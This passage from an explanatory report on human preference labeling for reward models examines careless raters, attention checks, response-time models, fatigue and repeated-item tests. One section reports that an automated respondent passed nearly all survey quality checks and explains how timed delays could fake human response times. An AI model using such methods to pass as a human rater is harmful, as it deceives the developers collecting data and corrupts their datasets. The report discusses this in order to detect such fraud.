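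Careless answers are harder to identify from coarse timing records. Ulitzsch and colleagues had times for individual questions as well as for whole screens. Their model classified 6.3% of answers as careless when it used the times for individual questions, and between 8.3% and 13.0% when it used one of three measures based on total or average times. In a simulation in which 5% of answers were careless, a simplified model that used screen times typically estimated 9.4%. Labeling software that logs one time for each comparison produces the coarser kind of data.

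### How well do the usual checks work?

An attention check is a question that everyone who reads it should answer the same way. Some checks give an instruction, such as "choose the response on the left", and others are absurd statements, such as "I have never brushed my teeth". *Careless responding detection revisited* (Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues, 2024) measured how well these and other checks work when the researchers know who is careless. In the first experiment, 357 Swiss conscripts watched a video of an officer candidate and rated the candidate's personality on 60 statements. The researchers randomly assigned them to answer carefully, to be careless in the last third, or to be careless throughout. The careless groups had to finish quickly without being caught.

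The table shows the probability that a check ranks a random careless person as more suspicious than a random careful one. A useless check would score 0.50.

| Check | Careless in the last third | Careless throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Three absurd statements | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Average response time | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Long runs of identical answers | No better than chance | 0.64 |
| Inconsistent answers to related statements | 0.86 | 0.88 |

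Average response time was good at detecting people who were careless throughout, but poor at detecting those who were careless only at the end, because the average included their earlier, slower answers.

The three absurd statements caught 47% of the people who were careless throughout, using a cutoff that wrongly flagged 5% of careful people. If 100 out of 1,000 raters were careless, a check with these error rates would catch 47 of them and wrongly flag 45 of the 900 careful ones. Combining all the effective checks except the absurd statements caught 73% at the same false-alarm rate. Using more absurd statements also helped. In another experiment, a set of eight scored between 0.89 and 0.98, and eight direct instructions tended to do worse. But eight checks are a lot to add to a short batch of comparisons, and Goldammer and colleagues warn that they may annoy people.

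Careful people sometimes fail attention checks too. Ulitzsch and colleagues cite a study in which some people gave an unexpected answer even after reading the question aloud.

Checking for runs of identical answers worked badly partly because Goldammer and colleagues had told people to avoid getting caught, and a long column of identical answers is easy to spot. Real raters may try less hard to hide their carelessness. But careful raters also produce runs by chance. If the software randomizes which response appears on the left, a careful rater who labels 500 pairs has about a 38% chance of choosing the same side at least ten times in a row. A limit of ten would therefore flag many careful raters, although a run of 25 would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

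Gold-standard items are ordinary tasks for which the developer already has a trusted answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used four examples on which earlier judges had agreed very strongly to test whether crowdworkers understood a subjective task. If a test had four pairs of responses and required the expected answer on all of them, a random clicker would pass 6% of the time, and a careful rater who agrees with each expected answer 95% of the time would pass only 81% of the time. With ten pairs and a pass mark of eight, the random clicker would pass 5% of the time and the careful rater 99%.

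These calculations assume that a rater who doesn't read clicks at random. A rater who always picks the longer response would pass easily if the longer response is better in most of the gold-standard pairs, so the developer should include plenty in which the shorter one is better. Pairs with strong agreement are also usually easy, so a rater could pass by noticing obvious flaws and still skip the reading that a difficult pair requires.

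Some researchers try to prevent fast answers instead of detecting them. Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues (2017) suggest that web surveys could promote more thoughtful answers by giving people feedback as they respond. In *Forcing respondents of online surveys to slow down*, Revilla, Ochoa and colleagues tested stronger measures on members of a Mexican survey panel. Some had to wait a minimum time before continuing, and others saw each page appear in stages. A minimum time would stop a rater from submitting a 6-second label, but it can't make the rater read. It would also hide how quickly a confident rater had decided, so a developer who wants to use response times as a sign of preference strength should avoid it.

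### What happens when researchers remove fast answers

Removing fast respondents from a survey often makes little difference to its results. MeasuringU, a research firm, describes a study of two surveys about attitudes towards heads of government, one in the United States and one in Germany, each with more than 1,000 paid participants. The researchers first removed a few people who had finished in 2 to 6 minutes, compared with a median of about half an hour. They then looked for pages that the remaining participants had answered too fast. Removing these fast answers hardly changed the findings.

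The fast answers may still have been careless, because a few random answers have little effect on an average over 1,000 people. If 73% of engaged raters prefer the politer response and 5% of all labels are random clicks, the observed figure is 72%. Ulitzsch and colleagues also found that their main results barely depended on how many answers they classed as careless. The estimated correlation between awareness of environmental issues and enjoyment of science was 0.43 whether they classed 6.3% or 13.0% of answers as careless. The result matters less for a dataset with one label per pair, where no other labels offset a careless click.

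Removing fast answers can also introduce a bias. Students who enjoyed science more tended to answer more attentively, so removing careless students would remove some of those with the least interest in science. With preference labels, the people who answer fast may be those with the strongest preferences. In the example with obvious pairs, a 10-second limit would remove 97% of the guesses, but also two thirds of the quick choices between obviously unequal responses. About 40% of the removed labels would be genuine, and most of those would express strong preferences.

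### Careless answers that take a long time

A rater who opens a comparison, watches an unrelated video for three minutes and then clicks at random will pass any filter that removes fast responses. If we treated those three minutes as decision time, we would conclude that the rater found the responses almost equally good. Long response times are hard to interpret even in ordinary surveys because a person may have left the survey open, as the Psychonomic Society's *Out-thinking sub-optimal survey responders* points out.

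Mixture models for rapid guessing are not designed to find slow, careless answers. The model of Ulitzsch and colleagues assumes that careless answers are on average no slower than attentive ones, and the version for individual questions didn't work until the researchers removed 29 response times longer than 90 seconds. Slow inattention can also distort the thresholds used to identify answers that are too fast. *Identifying quality responses using an analysis of response times* warns that people whose minds wander may be both slow and wrong, which changes the curve used to find the time at which accuracy falls to chance.

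We could add a third state for distracted raters. Suppose they account for 5% of labels, with a median time of 120 seconds and a wide spread (a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale). Another 10% of labels are quick guesses, and the rest are engaged answers with a median of 50 seconds, as before. An answer that takes 180 seconds then has about a 24% chance of coming from a distracted rater. The other 76% covers difficult texts, slow readers and close decisions.

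A developer can reduce the problem by excluding long idle pauses, as PERSONAJUDGE did, but this may also exclude some of the time spent reading.

### Raters who let a language model answer

All of these methods assume that a rater who makes no effort gives poor answers. Now that language models are widely available, a rater can use one to give good answers without reading anything.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers who collect written answers from crowdworkers. Of these, 44% said they had observed the use of language models in their data. Nearly all of that group had expected it, but half had been unsure what precautions to take. They most often detected it from the writing style or from unusually fast completion. Only the timing sign applies to a plain preference label, because a click on one of two responses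 has no writing style.

Timing is also an unreliable sign that a rater has pasted both responses into a chatbot and copied its choice. Doing so might take 30 seconds, which is well within the normal range for a pair with a median time of 50 seconds. Most of that time would go on copying, pasting and waiting, so it would vary little with how close the responses were in quality. The label might also match the gold-standard answers and the majority's choice, because language models are good at such judgements.

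In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models agreed with human coders more than paid crowdworkers did. The 165 crowdworkers each coded 20 texts from published research, and the researchers blocked copying and pasting and used several checks for bots and poor data. A check based on agreement could therefore favour a rater who secretly uses a language model over one who does the work. A developer trying to learn what people prefer would then be collecting a model's preferences.

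Software can also answer in place of a person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of quality checks in 6,000 trials. The checks included instructions, logic puzzles and questions designed to expose a machine. Passing attention checks is therefore no longer good evidence that a person read the question. Response times could be just as easy to fake. A program could wait one second for every four words, with some random variation, before it clicked. The mixture model would then classify its answers as engaged.

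Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept that AI poses potential challenges for surveys, but argue that Westwood and others overstate the threat and confuse several distinct risks. One member of the Rothschild team works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that found chatbots were not yet doing so. Two of the study's authors also work for Prolific, but an outside researcher called the work rigorous and added that coordinated fraud by people is a broader problem.

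The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an investigation into survey answers that looked automated. The investigation traced them to people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the payment. A rater like this might spend several minutes on two long responses, understand little of either and guess.

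## What do tiredness and practice do to speed and accuracy?

A rater may read less carefully in the fifth hour than in the first. Tiredness is harder to detect than careless clicking, partly because it has no single effect on response times. In the drift-diffusion model, a tired rater could gather evidence more slowly, which lengthens response times, or settle for less evidence, which shortens them. Occasional lapses in attention could also make a few answers very slow and leave the rest unchanged. Practice makes the same rater faster without making the labels worse.

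The table below shows these changes for a rater with a barrier of 1, a drift of 1 and a non-decision time of 1, all spent reading. The "better option" is the one the rater would prefer with full attention.

| Change in the rater | Chooses the better option | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 1.76 |
| Drift falls to 0.7 | 80% | 1.86 |
| Barrier falls to 0.7 | 80% | 1.42 |
| Drift falls to 0.7 and barrier to 0.93 | 79% | 1.76 |
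| Attention lapses for 5 time units in 5% of comparisons | 88% | 2.01 |
| Practice cuts reading time by a third | 88% | 1.43 |

Lower caution and faster reading save almost the same time, but only lower caution causes more mistakes. If drift and caution fall together, mistakes can rise from 12% to 21% while the mean time stays the same. Lapses raise the mean time but hardly change the median, because 95% of answers take as long as before.

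### People who have not slept

Losing a night's sleep should affect people more than an ordinary labeling shift, which should make these changes easier to detect. *Sleep deprivation affects multiple distinct cognitive processes* (2009) fitted a diffusion model to people's two-choice judgements about quantity and found that sleep loss impaired both the processing of evidence and the non-decision part of the response.

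In *Diffusion model for one-choice reaction-time tasks*, Ratcliff and Van Dongen studied a vigilance test in which people respond as soon as they notice a signal. Sleep-deprived people sometimes respond very slowly. The diffusion model reproduced these lapses, and its estimates of how fast people accumulated evidence matched independent predictions of their alertness.

In a more recent experiment, the effect of sleep loss depended on how hard the task was. *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* (Schlitter, Beauchamps and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 people after a normal night, a night without sleep, a night with three hours in bed, and another normal night. In the easier of two decision tasks, people responded to pictures of a certain colour, and neither drift nor caution changed reliably. In the harder task, the picture also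 had to match a target category, either living or non-living. Drift fell after the sleepless night and was still low after the short one. The day of testing accounted for about 14% of the variation in drift.

Schlitter and colleagues also report that caution fell in the harder task, but only after the short night. This result is doubtful because they give a p-value of 0.04, while their test statistic corresponds to about 0.1. The experiment also had no control group that slept normally, so practice could have hidden some of the harm from lost sleep.

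Sleep loss can slow people down on one test and speed them up on another. In *Acute sleep deprivation disrupts emotion, cognition, inflammation, and cortisol*, average response times on a vigilance test rose from 286 to 316 milliseconds after a sleepless night. Response times fell from 738 to 367 milliseconds on a gambling task in which people inflate a balloon that may burst, and from 2.2 to 1.8 seconds on a test of memory for objects, where accuracy did not drop. People took each test twice, so practice may explain some of the faster answers.

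### Long sessions and hard work

Staying on one task for hours can make people slower and less accurate. Boksem, Meijman and Lorist (2005), in *Effects of mental fatigue on attention*, had people do a visual attention task for three hours without rest. They became slower to respond, missed more targets, and reacted more often to things that were not targets.

Averages like these can hide large differences between people. *Time-Evolving Psychological Processes Over Repeated Decisions* (Gunawan, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed an experiment in which 19 people each made 840 decisions about the direction of moving dots. Average accuracy fell from about 90% to just above 80%, and responses slowed. But of three people whose results the paper plots separately, one became less accurate, one stayed about the same and one improved.

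Gunawan and colleagues compared several explanations of how drift and caution change over a session, using a close relative of the drift-diffusion model in which two accumulators race each other. In one version, each person's drift and caution followed a smooth trend. In another, they wandered from block to block. In a third, the person switched unpredictably between two states and tended to stay in each for a while. The switching model performed by far the best in all three experiments they analysed. In the moving-dots experiment, the smooth-trend model did worse than a model with no change.

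The two states in that experiment differed only in caution, which was about 20% lower in one than in the other when people were told to be accurate. In another experiment, people judged whether strings of letters were English words. In their more cautious state, they were also worse at rejecting the wrong answer, and their sensitivity on the hardest words was an estimated 30 to 45% lower. They required more evidence before answering but were less able to use it, so a slow answer could be poor even though the person was trying to be careful.

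Switching between levels of caution doesn't explain why people became slower and less accurate at the same time early in the experiment with moving dots. Higher caution would have made them more accurate, and the model did not reproduce this phase well.

Lin, Saunders and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of effort more directly by tiring people on purpose, in four studies with 686 students and online workers (*Strong Effort Manipulations Reduce Response Caution*). On one day, each person spent 5 to 20 minutes counting large and small squares, a task that became harder whenever they got it right. On another day, they watched a five-minute wildlife video. Afterwards, on both days, they named the colours in which words such as "red" and "blue" appeared.

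The counting task made people feel much more tired than the video did (they rated their fatigue 4.9 on average, compared with 2.1, on a scale from 1 to 7). But caution fell by only 0.15 standard deviations, and drift hardly changed. The drop in caution was clear in just two of the four studies. It was largest after the 5-minute task (0.32) and smallest after the 15-minute one (0.08), so it did not simply grow with the amount of work. The counting task also doubled people's frustration ratings, and they may have been less careful because they were annoyed.

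If raters react like this, they will answer slightly faster after demanding work. A developer who reads speed as preference strength would then think that preferences grow stronger towards the end of a session.

### Raters over weeks and months

These laboratory decisions take around a second. The largest study of fatigue in real labeling, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), found very little. It examined millions of labels from an online marketplace for small tasks, where people described images, wrote questions about them, or checked other people's questions and answers. It focused on workers who had completed at least 100 tasks of several minutes each.

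| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Accuracy here means agreement with the majority of other workers. The workers who checked answers also became about 25% faster, going from 4.5 seconds per answer to under 3.4. We would expect this from practice, but the speedup would badly mislead anyone who compared early and late response times to judge how sure the workers were.

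The workers' writing did become more repetitive. The share of distinct word pairs in consecutive tasks fell from 82% to 78% for descriptions and from 61% to 54% for questions. A few workers ended up writing generic sentences that were true of almost any image. Preference labels contain no text in which a developer could notice a similar change.

The study gives better evidence about changes over months than over hours. Hata and colleagues measured each worker's progress from their first task to their last, so tiredness that built up during an evening and disappeared overnight would mostly average out. Workers could also stop whenever they liked. Comparing two long chatbot responses may be more tiring than checking whether an answer fits a picture, which takes a few seconds.

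*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller project, in which three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement, measured by a kappa statistic where 1 means perfect agreement, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The median time per tweet also fell, from about 20 seconds in training to under 9.

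The timing suggests that rushing didn't cause the fall in agreement. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth, from 0.82 to 0.64, when their speed had levelled off. Across the whole dataset, they spent about as long on tweets they agreed about as on tweets they disagreed about. The early speed-up looks like an effect of practice, and the later decline in agreement didn't show up in response times.

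Two of the students started giving the same label many times in a row, which may be a sign of reduced attention. But a run of similar tweets would also produce repeated labels.

Abdulmumin and colleagues found that agreement was most strongly related to how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. This is only a correlation, and the longest gaps came in the later batches, which overlapped with tests and the end of the semester, when the students may have been busier, less interested or more tired. Students who labelled the same tweets within a minute of each other may also have been sitting together and talking about them. The software hid their labels from one another, but near-perfect agreement is surprising when the line between negative and neutral tweets was often unclear.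 Comparing tweets from the same batch would at least remove the differences between batches.

There is little direct evidence about fatigue in comparisons of chatbot responses. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports that quality fell by 0.08 per hour when raters made a plain choice, by 0.06 when they used a five-point scale, and by 0.03 when they used sliders to show how much they supported and opposed each response. Each group had only five raters, and Du neither defines this quality measure nor tests whether the differences could be due to chance. If quality ran from 0 to 1, a loss of 0.08 per hour would add up to 0.64 over an eight-hour day, so that rate is unlikely to hold for a full day.

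### Tired raters may leave

When raters can quit at any time, fatigue may be hard to see because the tired raters leave. Suppose 100 raters all start at 90% accuracy. Half never tire, and the other half fall to 80% after 100 labels. If everyone stayed, average accuracy would drop to 85%. If 40 of the 50 tired raters left, it would drop only to about 88%, and the developer might conclude that fatigue hardly matters.

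Hata and colleagues found strong evidence that people leave selectively, though not because of fatigue. They randomly assigned 1,134 workers to different standards for having their work accepted. Some had to get 96% of the test questions right and others 70%, and some could see their score. The workers who continued were about equally accurate whichever standard applied. But of the 267 who faced the high standard and could see their score, 200 stopped working once they fell below it instead of trying harder.

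The same could have happened in the large datasets. Only 177 of the 3,913 people who checked answers completed the 100 tasks needed to enter the main analysis. Their stable accuracy is good evidence about people who choose to do a lot of this work, but much weaker evidence about employees with a daily quota. To find out whether raters leave because they are tired, a developer could compare each leaver's last labels with that person's earlier ones.

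### Does making decisions wear people out?

Some psychologists have claimed more broadly that making many decisions or exercising self-control uses up a limited capacity, so later choices get worse. They call this decision fatigue or, in the case of self-control, ego depletion. The best-known example is a 2011 study of parole hearings in Israel by Shai Danziger and colleagues. Judges approved about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the rate recovered after a meal break.

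Critics argued that the pattern came from the order of the cases rather than a change in the judges. Prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, tended to come at the end of a session. Andreas Glöckner later showed in simulations that sensible planning could also produce part of the pattern. Approvals take longer than refusals, so judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break will end their sessions with more refusals.

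Laboratory evidence for ego depletion has also weakened. According to Lin and colleagues, an early analysis of 198 published tests estimated an effect of 0.62 standard deviations. *Cognitive Reserve?* reports that the effect disappeared when a later analysis corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. In a 2016 replication, 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people under a plan agreed in advance. Drummond and Philipp (2017) describe the effect the laboratories found as trivial and not significantly different from zero.

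The tiring task in that replication, crossing out certain instances of the letter "e" in a text, may have been too easy. Dang (2016), in a commentary on *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, points out that people in the original version first got into the habit of crossing out every "e" and then had to resist it. The replication left out the habit-forming step. But *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences* used a pair of tasks that should have made the effect as easy as possible to find, and still did not find it.

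Lin and colleagues suggest that fatigue may be easier to find in everyday work. They cite studies of hand-washing by hospital staff and of forecasts by financial analysts, but warn that field studies often can't rule out other explanations.

Raters may still tire, despite the failed replications. Ego depletion is the idea that effort on one task harms performance on a different one, whereas a rater does the same task for hours. Boksem and colleagues found clear deterioration in that situation. But the failed replications are a good reason not to assume that labels get worse after some fixed number of decisions, and not to discard late labels without checking whether they are worse.

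### Separating tired raters from harder pairs

As with the parole cases, the pairs at the end of a labeling session may differ from those at the beginning. For later batches, some developers choose pairs for which their reward model's predictions are least certain, and these are often close or difficult. Later batches may also come from an improved chatbot whose responses are more alike. In either case, raters would slow down and disagree more even if they weren't tired.

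Randomizing the order of the pairs separately for each rater solves most of this problem. Every pair is then equally likely to come early or late, so an average difference between early and late labels must come from the raters. Raters shouldn't be able to skip pairs or pick from a list, because tired raters might leave the long texts for someone else.

Randomizing the order of items can't separate fatigue from practice, since both grow as the session goes on. Breaks can help, because people recover from fatigue during a break but keep most of what they have learned. Suppose practice saves a rater 0.1 seconds with each label, and fatigue adds 0.05 seconds for each label since the last break. A rater who starts at 60 seconds per label will take 55 by the end of a 100-label session, which looks like practice alone. After a long break, the next label will take 50 seconds. The rater had no practice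 during the break, so the five-second drop comes from recovering from fatigue.

To make this comparison, the software should record how many labels each rater has given in total and since their last break. The developer should also schedule the breaks, because raters who choose their own may stop when they are tired or have just finished a difficult pair. A simple experiment would give half the raters a break after 50 labels and the other half a break after 100, then compare the two groups on labels 51 to 100. Both groups would have had the same practice, but only the first would have rested. The comparison could still understate the effect of fatigue if raters need a few labels to get back into the work after a break.

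To check whether tired raters' labels are worse, which response times alone would not show, the developer could have every rater label a fixed set of pairs, called anchor items. It is better to show each anchor to a rater only once, because a rater who sees it again may remember it and answer quickly. A random half of the raters would see it early in the session and the rest would see it late. The developer can then compare how often early and late labels match the answers of a separate panel that had plenty of time. Agreement among the tired raters would be a worse measure, because it could stay high if they all took the same shortcut.

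This requires many anchors. If agreement with the panel fell from 88% to 80%, the developer would need about 325 early and 325 late labels for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Fifty raters could provide these by labeling 13 anchors each, but that would be enough only to measure the average effect. The experiment with moving dots suggests that an average can combine raters who get worse with others who improve.

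## Which study designs and records can pull the causes apart?

We cannot infer how strongly a rater prefers a response from one choice and one response time, because both depend on at least five unknowns: preference strength, noise, response caution, reading time and attention. If a rater picks response A after 50 seconds, any row of the table below could explain it. The decision times are means from the drift-diffusion model, with time measured in units of ten seconds.

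| Rater | Drift | Barrier | Mean decision time | Rest of the 50 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a strong preference | 3 | 1 | 3.3 seconds | 46.7 seconds of reading |
| Has a weak preference and reads slightly less | 0.2 | 1 | 9.9 seconds | 40.1 seconds of reading |
| Has a weak preference, skims, then hesitates | 0.2 | 2 | 38 seconds | 12 seconds of reading |
| Takes a phone call and clicks at random | None | None | None | 50 seconds on the phone |

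For the first two raters, a difference of about 26 words in how much they read hides a fifteenfold difference in preference strength.

More labels from the same rater would rule out some of these explanations but would not show how much noise there is. Comparing response times only within one rater's answers, which researchers call stratification, removes the effect of the rater's habitual speed but not the effect of differences between texts.

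An average over many raters is easier to estimate. Echenique and colleagues prove that one choice and one response time from each of many anonymous raters can be enough, even if the raters' preferences differ. They count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, multiply it by a weight that depends on the response time, and take the average. With the right weights, the result estimates the raters' average drift.

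The weights depend on the barrier, which Echenique and colleagues assume is the same for everyone and estimate mainly from the fastest answers. In real labeling, a few careless clicks would make this estimate too low, and reading time would make it too high. They discuss adjustments for non-decision time and differing barriers only in appendices. Even when the method works, it doesn't measure the preference strength behind any single label.

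### What each cause should look like

To explain a particular rater's answers, we need other records. The table shows what we would expect from each cause.

| Cause | Same pair again, same sides | Same pair again, sides swapped | Other raters | Text read | Place in session | Better pay for careful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference | Same response | Same response | Mostly agree, unless tastes differ | Enough to see the difference | Any | Little change |
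| Weak preference | Sometimes reversed | Sometimes reversed | Split | Most of it | Any | Slower, still split |
| Difficulty | Sometimes reversed | Sometimes reversed | Laypeople split, experts agree | Most of it, some of it twice | Any | Slower and more accurate |
| Choosing the longer response | Same response | Same response | Agree if most people like the longer one | Very little | Any, perhaps more often late | Less common |
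| Always clicking one side | Same response | Other response | Agree half the time | Very little | Any, perhaps more often late | Less common |
| Clicking at random | Same response half the time | Same response half the time | Agree half the time | Very little | Any, perhaps more often late | Less common |
| Fatigue | Early and late answers differ | Early and late answers differ | Agree less often late | Less of it late | Late, with recovery after a break | Partial recovery |

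None of these signs alone is enough to identify the cause. Showing a rater the same pair again doesn't distinguish a strong preference from a habit of choosing by length, and a weak preference looks much like difficulty until an expert judges the same pair.

Pay is the hardest sign to use. A bonus for agreeing with the majority gives raters a reason to guess what others will say. A bonus for correct answers to questions about the text would reward reading without favoring any particular preference.

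### Repeating a 6-second answer

Suppose a rater has chosen A over B in 6 seconds, and we think there is a 60% chance that this was a strong preference and a 40% chance that it was a random click. Later, we show the same pair with the sides swapped. We assume that a rater with a strong preference picks the same response again 95% of the time, and that a random clicker does so 50% of the time. If the rater picks A again, the probability of a strong preference becomes

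$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.95}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = 0.74.$$

The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

| What the rater does when the pair returns | Probability of a strong preference |
|---|---|
| Not tested yet | 60% |
| Picks A once | 74% |
| Picks A twice | 84% |
| Picks A four times | 95% |
| Picks B once | 13% |
| Picks A once and B once | 22% |

A single reversal changes the estimate much more than a single repetition, because random clickers repeat themselves half the time by chance. Swapping the sides also matters, because a rater who always clicks on the left would pick A every time if A stayed there, and would seem to have a very strong preference.

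The 95% figure may be too high. In the small experiment reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated only 74% of the choices they had called "much better". At that rate, one repetition would raise the probability of a strong preference only to 69%, and one reversal would lower it only to 44%. A developer should therefore measure how often attentive raters repeat clear choices before drawing conclusions from one reversal.

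Raters may also remember their first answer to a repeated item and copy it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues recommend in *Position* (2026) putting at least 20 other items between the two showings, and using separate sessions where possible. They suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, 500 extra labels at 50 cents each add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

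Sixteen repeated pairs are enough to identify a rater who clicks at random throughout. Such a rater would give the same answer on 13 or more of the pairs only 1% of the time, while a rater who repeats 95% of choices would do so 99% of the time. Sixteen pairs are too few to distinguish a rater who repeats 80% of choices from one who repeats 90%.

### Ruling out a length rule

A rater who always picks the longer response would pass this test as easily as one with a strong preference. Suppose the initial 60% combines a 45% chance of a strong preference with a 15% chance of a length rule, and that both kinds of rater repeat their choice 95% of the time. After two matching repetitions, the chance of a random click has fallen from 40% to 16%, but a strong preference is still three times as likely as a length rule (63% and 21%), and further repetitions of this pair would not change that ratio.

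We can distinguish a strong preference from a length rule by also using pairs in which both responses are the same length. A rater who chooses by length can't apply that rule to these pairs, and will repeat only about half of their choices unless they switch to another rule. If the rater repeats their choice on three such pairs, the probability of a strong preference rises from 63% to 92%. This assumes that the rater has strong preferences on the same-length pairs too, and approaches every pair in the same way. A rater who reads some pairs and applies the length rule to others would be harder to classify.

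We can use matched pairs without knowing which response is better. When we do know, pairs in which the longer response is clearly worse are more efficient. A rater with a length rule might pick the better response in 5% of these pairs and an attentive rater in 95%, so one choice of the better response multiplies the odds of attentive reading over the rule by 19. One repetition on a matched pair multiplies them by only 1.9.

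### Answers without a preference behind them

A rater who reverses an answer may have been paying attention but had no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Converse called these answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

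Ghafouri and colleagues propose four types of answer:

- A *non-attitude* has no preference behind it.
- A *constructed preference* is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out at the time.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a problem with the task, such as a confusing scale or a rater who didn't read the response.
- A *genuine preference* reflects the rater's values or tastes, though the rater may not have fully settled on it.

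They argue that one answer can't show which type it is, so developers need to ask again under different conditions. But a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be very consistent when asked again, and may still be answering a different question from a rater who takes it to mean "supportive".

The researchers looked for inconsistent answers in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses. In 44 cases, a person's ratings of the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. They classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

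These proportions depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. They classed a case as a non-attitude if they could not think of a plausible reason to prefer one rating to another, so they put every inconsistent rating of a greeting in that category. They also studied only inconsistent cases, so we can't use the proportions to estimate how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to a chatbot was, from 0 to 100. No one rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of requests with similar meanings. On three pairs they considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request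 for help manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

The raters may have thought these requests were different. On average, they rated the first about 15 points higher, perhaps because the second mentions maximizing power output, which sounds more like ordinary engineering.

### Could inattention explain the inconsistency?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain raters' inconsistencies, because these persist among people who pass attention checks and answer consistently on clear items, and because they vary with wording and content. They give no figures for the attention checks, so the first reason is hard to assess.

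Their data do give some support to the second part. One of the three equivalent pairs asked harmless questions about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs, and only 5% of people rated the two more than 30 points apart, compared with 24% on the reactor pair. Two random ratings between 0 and 100 differ by more than 30 points 49% of the time, so random answers from about 10% of people could explain all of that 5%. Those people would account for only 5 of the 24 percentage points on the reactor pair, leaving about four fifths of the large differences there unexplained.

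People may have paid less attention to the reactor requests, though, because the technical language was harder to read. Someone who skims a difficult text may notice "alarms" in one version and miss "shutdown" in the other, so their answers could change with the wording rather than at random. Records of how people read the requests would help separate this explanation from a preference that really changes with the wording.

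The paper reports that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests, but its appendix gives lower figures. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and compared their majority verdict with that of the full pool. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11 verdicts. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure probably combines the two.

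This analysis also defines inconsistency differently, as how much a person's ratings vary within a topic relative to how much they vary across random sets of requests. But Li and colleagues had a language model write versions of each request ranging from benign to clearly harmful, and chose a mixture for the dataset. A careful rater should therefore give quite different scores to requests on the same topic, and removing raters whose scores vary within a topic could remove some who noticed the differences.

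The less consistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Filtering them out would therefore make the labels stricter as well as more consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this would improve a reward model.

For pairwise labels, a developer could let raters answer "no preference" and "I can't judge" separately. If forced to pick, raters who find two responses equally good and raters who have no opinion would both choose each response about half the time, though only the first group has a useful answer to give.

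### Separating reading from choosing

In the earlier example, reading time has a standard deviation of 10 seconds and decision time has one of 3 seconds. Answering follow-up questions before submitting might add independent variation with a standard deviation of 20 seconds. The table shows how much of the variance in the recorded time comes from the decision.

| What the software logs | Share of variance from the decision |
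|---|---|
| One time for reading, choosing and follow-up questions | 2% |
| Time up to the first choice | 8% |
| Time up to the first choice, with all but 2 seconds of the reading variation removed | 69% |

The first improvement, which takes almost no work, is to have the software record when the rater first selects a response, before it asks how much better that response is or why. It should also record any later change, since a rater who switches after writing a justification may have found the pair difficult.

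Timing the reading is harder. The software could show the request and each response on separate screens, or ask raters to press a button when they finish reading. But neither method helps with raters who make up their minds while reading. Separate screens also make it harder to compare the responses, which may change the judgement.

Developers should keep the reading time even if they subtract it when estimating preference strength, because a very short reading time is useful evidence of carelessness if careless raters skip the text. Ulitzsch and colleagues note that if careless people instead read a question in the same way as attentive people, reading time reflects reading speed rather than attention, so researchers should leave it out when looking for careless answers.

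### What raters read before they choose

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded this process in detail and published the results as a dataset called PreferRead. They took 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses, and three raters judged which response in each pair was more helpful. The interface blurred all the text, and raters moved the mouse over words to reveal them. The 300 raters each judged ten pairs, and the request and two responses together averaged 356 words. Raters gave a reason only after choosing, so the reading record doesn't include that step.

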